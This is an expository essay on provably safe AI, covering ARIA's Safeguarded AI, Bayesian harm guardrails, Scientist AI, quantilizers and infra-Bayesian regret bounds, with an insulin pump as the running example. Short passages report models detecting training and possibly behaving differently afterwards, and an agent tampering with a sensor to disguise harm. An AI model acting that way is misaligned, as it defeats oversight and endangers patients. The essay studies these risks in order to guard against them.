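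The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into research on AI with mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann, the programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to show that the most capable AI systems could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under such guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers that check proofs. One part of the programme would develop mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

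In November 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, announced that he had dropped the machine learning part, a decision he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The most capable commercial models had improved faster than he expected for about a year. He now thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without help, so a dedicated team would be much less valuable. ARIA was about to choose that team, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. He agreed when a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

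The £18 million set aside for machine learning went to the tools instead. Ammann, who has since become director, describes the new plan in the May 2026 thesis. One aim is a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a database that lets many AI agents work on the same proof in parallel and stores a theorem only after checking its proof. The tools will be open source, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train their models. A proof checker gives a training signal that is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the code has to be correct in every case.

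Ammann also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme no longer relies on one and aims instead to make society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity. The need is urgent because AI systems are getting better at hacking, and HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand attacks. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

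Choosing a firewall seems technically sensible, since its specification concerns data rather than the human body or the economy. It is also a retreat from the original goal, because a verified firewall makes it harder for an AI system to break into a power station but provides no guarantee about the AI system itself. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open how quickly its methods can spread from software to physical systems such as medical devices.

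### When the specification is wrong

A proof assistant does not check whether a specification matches what people want. For example, a function that always returns 0 also satisfies the theorem about the dose limiter. Lean would accept the proof, but a pump with that function would deliver no insulin. The designer could add the requirement that any dose of up to 100 tenths of a unit pass through unchanged, which leaves only one possible output for each of those doses.

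Experience with benchmarks suggests that even experts often make such mistakes. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The specifications tended to demand too little, for example by not covering unusual inputs. In another 13 problems, the English description was ambiguous. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9 per cent of the specifications to be too weak and another 15 per cent to be poor translations of the originals.

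A specification can also be correct but omit an essential requirement. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming contest problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran them on the contests' own tests, only 6 passed, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The specification had not included a time limit. Similarly, a pump controller would be useless if it took an hour to calculate a correct dose.

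AI can help find some of these errors. In the benchmark of Ye and colleagues, an agent can submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification. Such proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Suppose an insulin pump must deliver at least one unit whenever glucose is above 250 mg/dL, and must deliver nothing while more than three units are still active. The pump cannot obey both rules when a patient is at 260 with four units active, and an agent could prove this. But if a specification is consistent, no proof can show that it omits something the patient cares about.

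With verification, people therefore review the specification instead of the code. This helps more when the specification is much shorter than the code, as it is for a sorting program, than when a complete specification would be nearly as long. For this reason, Ammann's thesis devotes a line of research to helping people write and audit specifications.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes another concern, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof about an AI system in the real world would assume current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This risk seems minor for a program, since new physics is unlikely to change how an existing chip adds numbers, and a physical flaw in the chip is much more likely.

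### Abilities that may have no short program

A network is already a program, and anyone can write out its multiplications and additions in Python, but the result would be as hard to verify as the network. The proposal needs a program whose structure makes a proof possible, and nobody knows whether one exists for abilities such as recognising a pedestrian or holding a conversation. Decades of work on hand-written vision programs never came close to what networks achieve. Such programs may be hard to write because these abilities depend on millions of small regularities rather than a few rules.

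Tegmark replies that most of a large language model's parameters probably store facts, not algorithms. In a talk on provably safe AI, he predicted that researchers would learn to separate the two and prove things only about the smaller, algorithmic part. If 99 per cent of a trillion-parameter model were facts, a proof would still have to cover 10 billion parameters, but not the rest. The facts can also matter for safety, since a medical assistant with a flawless algorithm could kill a patient if its database contained the wrong maximum dose.

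In a later talk, from November 2025, Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of its knowledge a system can express as code grows with its intelligence. Cats cannot write code at all, and humans can express a modest fraction of what they know. If so, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at turning its own knowledge into verified programs. He gives no experiment or proof, and two species are weak evidence for a trend.

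Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that nobody can extract may grow. Suppose a network has 100 units of knowledge and can express 10 per cent of it as code, which leaves 90 units unextracted. If a more intelligent successor has 1,000 units and can express half of them, 500 remain unextracted. Its developer could deploy far more verified software than before, but would also give up more knowledge by not deploying the network itself.

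## Bounding the probability of harm by Bayesian reasoning

A proof about a patient's glucose depends on a world model, and the patient's records may fit more than one. Bayesian reasoning keeps all the candidate models, or theories, and gives each one a weight, which starts as the theory's prior probability. After each observation, we multiply each theory's weight by the probability of that observation under the theory, then rescale the weights to add up to 1 to get the posterior.

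Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the posterior as a guardrail. It would check each action of an AI system just before the action takes effect, and block the action if it is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible theory. (A learned posterior of this kind is at level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models.)

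### Two theories and one dose

Suppose a pump's controller proposes a dose of 4 units. Under one theory, with a weight of 0.99, the patient responds normally to insulin and the dose causes a severe low with probability 0.001. Under the other, with a weight of 0.01, the patient is unusually sensitive and the probability is 0.2. The average is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.003.

If the limit is 0.01, a guardrail that uses the average permits the dose. A cautious guardrail that counts every theory with a weight of at least 0.01 uses the higher figure, 0.2, and rejects the dose.

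If the weights are right, the average is too, and about three in 1,000 patients with such records would have a severe low after this dose. But the average depends heavily on the weights. If the second theory's weight were 0.05, the average would be 0.011 and the dose would fail. The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A sensitive patient who took this dose every day would have an 89 per cent chance of a severe low within ten days. The cautious guardrail avoids this by treating the plausible theories' probabilities of harm as a set, as under Knightian uncertainty, and using the highest.

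### Independent observations

The first result of Bengio and colleagues assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The set of theories may be infinite but must be countable, with no two theories identical, and it must include the true theory with positive prior weight. The posterior weight of the true theory then converges to 1 with probability 1. The proof uses a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which gives convergence for almost every theory drawn from the prior. Any exceptions have zero prior weight, so the true theory cannot be one of them.

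How fast this happens depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose glucose drops sharply after breakfast on 10 per cent of days under the normal theory and on 50 per cent under the sensitive one. If the patient is sensitive, each day adds an average of 0.51 to the natural logarithm of the sensitive theory's odds. Those odds start at 1 to 99, which has a logarithm of −4.6, so the two theories become equally probable after about nine days.

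To bound the harm, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight w and harm probability h. Write w* and h* for the true theory's values, and w′ and h′ for those of the theory it picks. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

w* × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w* × h*,

and dividing by w* shows that h′ is at least h*. In the example the products are 0.00099 and 0.002, so the guardrail picks the sensitive theory and rejects the dose.

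The weakness is that the theorem guarantees the bound eventually but not on any particular day, because nobody knows when the true theory will outweigh the others. If a few unrepresentative days had reduced the sensitive theory's weight to 0.001, its product would be only 0.0002. The guardrail would then pick the normal theory and permit the dose, even for a sensitive patient.

### Observations that depend on one another

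An insulin pump's data are not independent, because yesterday's dose affects today's glucose and the controller chooses which doses appear in the data. Bengio and colleagues' second result allows any such dependence. The true theory's weight may no longer converge to 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far.

The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's weight. If an observation z has probability p(z) under the true theory and q(z) on the weighted average of all theories, seeing z multiplies W by q(z)/p(z). The expected value of this factor is the sum of p(z) × q(z)/p(z), which is a sum of the q(z) and so at most 1. W is therefore a supermartingale, like some of the certificates for controllers, and the same inequality gives

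P(the true theory's weight ever falls below δ × its prior weight) ≤ δ.

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its posterior weight stays at or above 0.0005 forever with probability at least 95 per cent. No better bound is possible in general, because a misleading first observation can reduce the weight to about δ times its prior value, and if the theories agree about all later observations, the weight never recovers.

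The guardrail now sorts the theories by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the heavier ones. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in this set, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the set.

This holds for every action at every time, so δ does not accumulate from day to day, but the risk of harm from the permitted doses does.

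A simpler bound is the largest product of weight and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. For the dose, this gives 0.002/0.0005 = 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

### The price in refused actions

Caution can rule out many safe actions when there are many minor theories. Suppose the main theory has a weight of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. Under each of the ten, a different 8 per cent of the possible doses are dangerous. A guardrail that takes all ten into account rejects 80 per cent of doses. All of these rejections are unnecessary if the main theory is true, and nine in ten are unnecessary if one of the minor theories is true.

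More data can help. In the breakfast example, each day without a sharp drop multiplies the sensitive theory's odds by 0.5/0.9. With α = 0.001, four such days in a row would remove it from the set, and the guardrail would permit the 4-unit dose. But if the theories' predictions differ only for doses above 3 units, and the guardrail rejects all of those doses, the pump never collects the evidence needed to distinguish between the theories.

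Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines each action's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at first. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, which puts reward in conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

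When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions. A 95 per cent guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

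In one test, the overall result overstated how well the guardrail worked at larger values of α. Its estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50 per cent. Across all actions, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because it did better on less dangerous actions.

### Pessimistic agents and cautious imitation

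One way to resolve the deadlock over evidence is to let a mentor, such as a physician, sometimes choose the action for the agent. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter analysed this approach in *Pessimism about Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent calculates the expected reward of each possible policy under the worst plausible theory for that policy. It then either follows the policy with the highest result or defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an unprecedented kind of event. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

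Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) apply a similar idea to imitation. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible theories of how the demonstrator acts, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose a physician chooses 4 units with probability 0.7 and 5 units with probability 0.3 under one theory, and each with probability 0.5 under another. The imitator chooses 4 units with probability 0.5 and 5 units with probability 0.3, and asks the physician the remaining 20 per cent of the time. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator never takes an action more often than the physician would, so an event that would be very unlikely with the physician in charge stays unlikely.

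The 2024 guardrail uses a variant of the set of theories in this imitation result. The imitator needs no definition of harm, but there is no reason to expect it to outperform the physician. The pessimistic agent may improve on its mentor, but it needs a reward, and its main safety result covers only unprecedented events. A guardrail can supervise any kind of agent, as long as someone can define harm.

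### Training a network to match the posterior

A hundred yes-or-no facts about the body allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) theories, too many for any computer to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference, in which a network learns to directly produce posterior probabilities or samples from the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before anyone uses the system.

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is one such network. It builds a theory piece by piece, for example by adding one causal link after another, and it should end up building each theory with a probability equal to its posterior weight. Let R be a theory's prior weight times the probability of the data under it. R is often easy to calculate for a single theory, whereas Z, the sum of R over all theories, is not. If there is only one way to build each theory, the network is correct when

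Z × P(the network builds the theory) = R

for every theory. Gradient search adjusts the network, together with an estimate of Z, to reduce the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Take two theories with R equal to 0.06 and 0.02, so that Z is 0.08. A network that builds each of them half the time has squared differences of 0.16 and 0.48. At probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, both are zero.

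The search therefore has a known correct answer. The metric cannot fall below zero, and if it covers every theory, only the exact posterior reaches zero. Optimising this metric harder does not push the network past the target, whereas optimising a proxy such as average glucose could.

But the metric can be misleading if training covers only the theories the network already builds. Suppose the network always builds the first theory and estimates Z as 0.06. The two sides then agree exactly for every theory it builds, even though it has missed one with a posterior weight of 0.25. A guardrail depends on such neglected theories, so training must also include theories from other sources. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

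### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), one intended use is to estimate the chance that an AI agent's action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

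*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed safety argument for the predictor at the centre of this design. The predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code is true. Two features should keep it from acquiring goals.

The first is contextualisation, in which a program rewrites most text before training as a record of who claimed what. "A forum user wrote in 2024 that 10 units at bedtime is safe" enters the data as a fact, while "10 units at bedtime is safe" remains a hypothesis whose probability the predictor has to estimate. During training, a second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might account for each record, one of which must be that the claim is true. The predictor thus learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

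Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody hears it. Suppose patients eat when they hear a warning of low glucose. A predictor rewarded for its accuracy in use could learn to make forecasts that make themselves come true. A consequence-invariant predictor trains on a fixed set of past data. It may still calculate the effect of a forecast. If the probability of low glucose is 0.4 − 0.6q after the patient hears a forecast of q, only a forecast of 0.25 remains correct. Separate code that people can audit chooses which forecast to release.

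That code also contains a guardrail that compares the predicted odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds rises by too much. This rule uses a single estimate of the posterior probability, which averages over theories, so it lacks the 2024 guardrail's protection against a dangerous minority theory. It can also block a small increase in risk while allowing a much larger one. If the odds may at most double, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent but releases one that raises it from 20 to 30 per cent. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is false for a pump that stops delivering insulin.

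### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

A predictor could have a low training loss and still understate the danger of exactly those answers that advance a harmful plan. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues is about this possibility. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar loss. Let F be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random, and C the largest factor by which training increases the fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

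P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × F.

If F is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The proof is short, because if the fraction is at most C × F in every band, it is at most C × F overall. Showing that C and F are small is the difficult part, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that F is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful because a single false belief, such as that messages from a particular clinic are always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors.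 If 1 per cent of predictors in a band held that belief, F would be at least 1 per cent.

The paper argues that C should be small because nothing in training rewards dangerous predictors for being dangerous. This rules out direct selection for danger, but not an accidental link between danger and something that training does favour. The paper reports no experiments, but suggests that researchers search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could refute a claim that F is small but could not confirm it.

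Another study listed on LawZero's research page found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed by altering the models' internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a training technique, so a model might detect that it is in training without any clue in the text, and behave differently once training ends.

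### Whether the true theory is on the list

Both 2024 bounds fail if the true theory has no prior weight. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The posterior weight of each theory will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, so a guardrail that relied on these weights would never settle. Even when the posterior settles on the theory that best predicts the data, that theory may be wrong about harm. A model of the body that leaves out alcohol could predict ordinary days very well but miss the harm caused by drinking.

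The 2026 paper instead allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and code, which should cover every known scientific model. The prior then has to spread its weight over far more theories. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 95 per cent guarantee from the 2024 bound needs an α below 4 × 10⁻³². With an α that small, the guardrail would have to include theories that are almost certainly false. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight in advance, so a designer cannot be sure that any chosen α is small enough.

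Harm also needs a definition. The posterior can spread its weight over several interpretations of an instruction such as "do not endanger the patient", and a cautious guardrail can then apply the strictest plausible one. But the data must contain some information about harm, and recorded harm can differ from actual harm. While a glucose sensor works, the theory that harm is low glucose and the theory that harm is a low sensor reading fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the glucose theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but once the sensor has failed, its readings favour the wrong theory.

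### What survives finite computation

The bound for independent data eventually holds, but it doesn't specify when, so it offers no assurance after any finite number of observations, even with unlimited computing power. The bound for dependent data holds from the start, but only if the guardrail uses the exact weights and evaluates every theory in the set.

An incomplete search can underestimate the danger. If it finds a plausible theory under which a dose is harmful, the guardrail is right to refuse the dose, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. By contrast, stopping a sound network verifier early leaves a bound that is too pessimistic but still true.

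A known bound on the error would solve this. If the estimated risk is 0.003 and the estimate is never more than 0.005 too low, the true risk is at most 0.008 and the dose meets a risk limit of 0.01. The 2026 paper assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on typical queries as computation grows, and shows that confident errors then become vanishingly rare. It gives no rate of convergence. Its assumption also does not cover an agent that looks for loopholes, because such an agent, like an attacker who searches for a harmful prompt, does not produce typical queries.

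The theorem about dangerous predictors covers every training step, so it does not need infinite computation, but it gives no number until someone bounds C and F. A simpler result in the same paper needs neither bound. It shows that the system becomes safe in the limit if the predictor converges to the posterior and a guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

For an insulin pump, exact calculation may be possible. A designer could combine 100 values for a patient's sensitivity to insulin with 100 for the effect of carbohydrate to get 10,000 theories. A small computer could update all their weights every five minutes. With equal priors, a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below 0.000005. If the evidence accumulates as fast as it would for a normal patient in the breakfast example, a false theory drops out of the set after about a month. The guarantee would then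 hold in full, assuming one of the 10,000 theories is exactly true. A real patient's sensitivity lies somewhere between the listed values and changes during an illness, so the designer would still have to prove that a nearly true theory is good enough.

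## Agents designed from a theory with performance bounds

Some researchers reverse the usual order of work in machine learning. They start with a mathematical theory of how a good agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal) behaves. Then they look for an algorithm that provably behaves this way, and only then for a practical system.

### The case for theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the best-known case for this order in its agent foundations agenda. MIRI compares agent design with computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Computers did not beat the world champion until 1997, but after 1950 programmers knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. MIRI argues that nobody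 can yet describe an agent that would reliably pursue its designers' goals in the real world, even with unlimited computing power. Without such a description, it is hard to tell whether a practical design leaves out something essential.

Critics can object that the theory may never apply to the systems people build. Today's leading models are networks found by gradient search, and a theorem about an algorithm that nobody runs does not cover them. The chess example also supports this objection, since 47 years is a long time to wait. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, instead starts from networks as they are and examines how training shapes their behaviour in new situations.

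The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads the most developed theory-first programme. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether it will do so in time. A supporter commented that even an unfinished theory could expose pitfalls or supply tools for other methods, and considers this far more likely than a provably aligned AI.

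### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers is a small, complete theory of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the work, explains that an agent maximising a score may find a solution that nobody wanted, such as making money on the stock market in a way that causes a crash. A quantilizer instead chooses at random among the better actions that a trusted source might have taken anyway.

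The designer supplies a metric, a fraction q, and a base distribution γ, which gives the trusted source's probability of each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the metric and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to q. It then samples from these in proportion to γ. Suppose that doctors treating a patient choose 4, 5, 6 or 7 units with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that the metric scores larger doses higher. With q = 0.1, the best tenth is all the 7-unit doses and a third of the 6-unit doses, so the quantilizer chooses each of these two doses half the time.

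Since sampling from a fraction q of the base can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of any action a is at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a),

where the sums run over all actions. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's.

The designer only has to know that costs are low when doctors choose, not what the cost function is. If 0.1 per cent of the doctors' doses are dangerous, we can set c to 1 for those doses and 0 for the rest. With q = 0.1, at most 1 per cent of the quantilizer's doses are dangerous, however bad the metric is. The rate reaches 1 per cent only if the metric ranks every dangerous dose in the top tenth. With the same metric, an agent that always took the top-ranked dose might choose a dangerous one every time.

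No other rule with the same guarantee scores higher on the metric. The bound must hold for every possible cost, including one that is 1 for a single dose and 0 for all others, so a rule must keep the probability of each dose a at or below γ(a)/q. The quantilizer scores highest under these caps because it gives the top-ranked dose as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the total reaches 1.

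A designer can get nearly the same result by drawing ten doses from the base and using the best. The probability that a particular dose a is among the ten is at most 10γ(a), so the same bound holds. The gain is modest, because the pump does about as well as the best of ten doctors' suggestions. With q at one in a million it could do much better, but the bound on the risk would be a million times the doctors' rate, and drawing a million candidates for every dose would take a lot of computation. A participant in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

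### Chains of choices

The bound weakens quickly when an agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose a patient comes to harm only after three unusually large doses in succession, and doctors give such a dose one time in 100, independently each time. The probability of harm is then one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step may give a large dose one time in ten, which raises the probability to one in 1,000. Over n steps, the probability of harm can rise by a factor of 10ⁿ. The earlier choices may also put the patient in a state that doctors rarely see, where their usual choices are a poor guide.

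The designer could instead apply the quantilizer once a day, to a complete plan for the day. The risk of each kind of bad day then rises by at most a factor of 10. But a pump that acts every five minutes makes 288 choices a day. If it spreads the factor of 10 evenly across them, each choice can become at most 10^(1/288) ≈ 1.008 times as likely as it was under the doctors, so the pump would behave almost exactly as they do.

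Quantilizers also depend on a base that is already safe. If 5 per cent of the doctors' doses are dangerous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose a dangerous dose up to 50 per cent of the time. For a task that nobody has done safely before, there is no safe base to sample from.

### Regret

Kosoy's agenda aims at agents that find out for themselves how to act well. The usual measure of success in learning theory is regret, the reward an agent loses because it did not know at the start what the best action was. In the simplest setting, a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions (or "arms", after slot machines) and receives a reward. After N rounds,

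regret = N × (expected reward of the best action) − (expected total reward of the agent).

Suppose one pump setting keeps a patient in range on 80 per cent of days and another on 70 per cent. Somebody who knew this would always use the first setting and expect 800 good days out of 1,000. A learner that spends 100 days on the worse setting can expect 790, so its regret is 10 good days.

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than N, which means that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. One standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is large for actions with little data. If the optimistic estimate is right, the agent does well, and if it is wrong, the agent learns something. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, quotes a bound for k actions with rewards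 between −1 and 1:

regret ≤ 8√(kN ln N) + 3k.

With two actions, this bound is close to useless over 1,000 rounds, where it allows an average loss of 0.95 per round, but over a million rounds it allows only 0.04.

### Traps

UCB learns by trying actions, so it relies on no single action doing lasting damage. Ordinary regret bounds do not hold when the agent can fall into a trap, which is a mistake from which it can never recover.

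Suppose a pump can use a cautious setting, which gives a reward of 0.5 a day, or a bold one. In one possible world, the bold setting gives a reward of 1 a day. In the other, it kills the patient, and the reward is 0 from then on. The two worlds look the same until the pump tries the bold setting. If it waits τ days out of N before trying, its regret is 0.5τ in the first world and 0.5(N − τ) in the second. These add up to 0.5N for any τ, so whatever learning algorithm the pump uses, its regret is at least 0.25N in one of the worlds.

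For a Bayesian agent that gives the deadly world a probability of 1 per cent, trying the bold setting is Bayes-optimal, meaning best on average, because it is worth about 0.99 a day. Traps raise two separate problems, according to discussion of Kosoy's agenda. Calculating the Bayes-optimal policy becomes intractable even for a few simple hypotheses, and it is unclear what it would mean to learn an environment with traps, or how fast an agent could do so.

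People often cope with traps, as a commenter on the agenda points out. Humans evolved to step back from cliffs through the deaths of those who did not. Scientists look for a cheap, safe experiment that tests a theory before they rely on it. A doctor raises an insulin dose from 4 units to 4.2, not to 20. All of this depends on knowing something in advance, for example that the harm from insulin grows gradually with the dose. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent gets such knowledge from a mentor.

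### Why the true world is not on the list

Most regret bounds also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this assumption hopeless for an agent that acts in the physical world. An exact description of that world would have an astronomical number of states, and the agent would have to simulate them on a computer that is only a tiny part of that world.

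Other agents create a further difficulty, known as the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other uses some strategy from a class H. An algorithm that learns to do well against every strategy in H is usually more complicated than anything in H. If Bob uses such an algorithm, his strategy is not among Alice's hypotheses, and enlarging H to include it requires an even more complicated learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) write in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that finding a natural class that contains its own learner is still an open problem, despite some progress.

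One alternative is to assume nothing about the world and compare the agent with the best policy in a fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak note that the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so this approach works only for small classes.

### Infra-Bayesian decisions

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer is infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses that describe the world only partly. For each action, a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes (one that contains every mixture of its members) and leaves open which distribution applies. The agent handles this uncertainty, known as Knightian uncertainty, by picking the action with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution in that action's set.

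Suppose a patient skips an announced snack with a probability s between 0.1 and 0.5, and nothing more is known about s. A dose of 4 units is worth 1 if the patient eats and 0 if not. A dose of 2 units is worth 0.7 and 0.6 in the same two cases. The expected values are

4 units: 1 − s, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9;
2 units: 0.7 − 0.1s, which lies between 0.65 and 0.69.

The worst values are 0.5 for 4 units and 0.65 for 2 units, so an infra-Bayesian agent chooses 2 units. An agent that used the midpoint, s = 0.3, would get 0.70 for 4 units and 0.67 for 2 units, and would choose 4 units. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst probability, not the worst outcome, so it does not assume that the patient always skips the snack.

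Many people make decisions in this way. In an experiment that Kosoy describes, subjects pay less to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn if they don't know the mix of red and black than if they know it is half and half, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black would have to add up to $100. If the probability of red may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case rule values each bet at $40. The rule also makes randomising worthwhile, since an agent that tosses a coin to choose a colour has an expected win of $50 whatever the urn contains.

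### Learning a partial description

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn which partial description, or hypothesis, is true. In each round of a robust bandit (an "imprecise bandit" in Kosoy's thesis), the agent picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified, and its choices may depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best worst-case value achievable by someone who knew the true hypothesis.

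One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who sets the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three symptoms. The first symptom depends on the doses and an unknown number specific to the patient. The second may vary with the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The third depends on the doses, on further unknown numbers and on which of the other two symptoms are present. The doctor has to learn the unknown numbers and choose doses that work well even in the worst case for the second symptom.

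Kosoy's main theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations about average outcomes. For a pump, such a hypothesis might fix the average amount of carbohydrate in a day but leave its division between lunch and dinner open. The regret after N rounds is at most about

R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N / S,

apart from constants, logarithms and a smaller term. Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, W is the number of equations, and R measures their scale. S measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze the edge, a tiny error in an equation can change which outcomes it allows by a lot, so a small S makes learning slow.

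Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor Z² to Z, which for ten dimensions lowers it from 100 to 10. Their forecasting algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an account, which gains money when the hypothesis is true and the forecast lies outside what it allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the total amount of money never changes. The forecasts therefore cannot keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because its account would eventually exceed the total. For a million hypotheses and 95 per cent confidence, the total squared error of the forecasts, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, is at most ln(2,000,000/0.05), or about 17.5, for any number of rounds.

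A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. For example, if the hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high. The design therefore includes one more account, which wins money whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward.

Such an agent can still do well in a favourable environment, despite its worst-case rule. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some vaguer than others. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

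### From one-off choices to a patient's day

Appel and Kosoy also study episodes that consist of several steps, such as a day on a pump. With H steps in an episode, S possible states (S no longer stands for the angle), A actions and T episodes, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

For a problem with 24 steps, 10 states, 5 actions and a reward scaled so that no policy can be sure of more than 1 a day, the bound on total loss after T days is 1,697√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average loss is therefore guaranteed to fall below 0.1 a day only after about 290 million days. The agent may learn much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case, but the bound is worthless as a guarantee for one patient.

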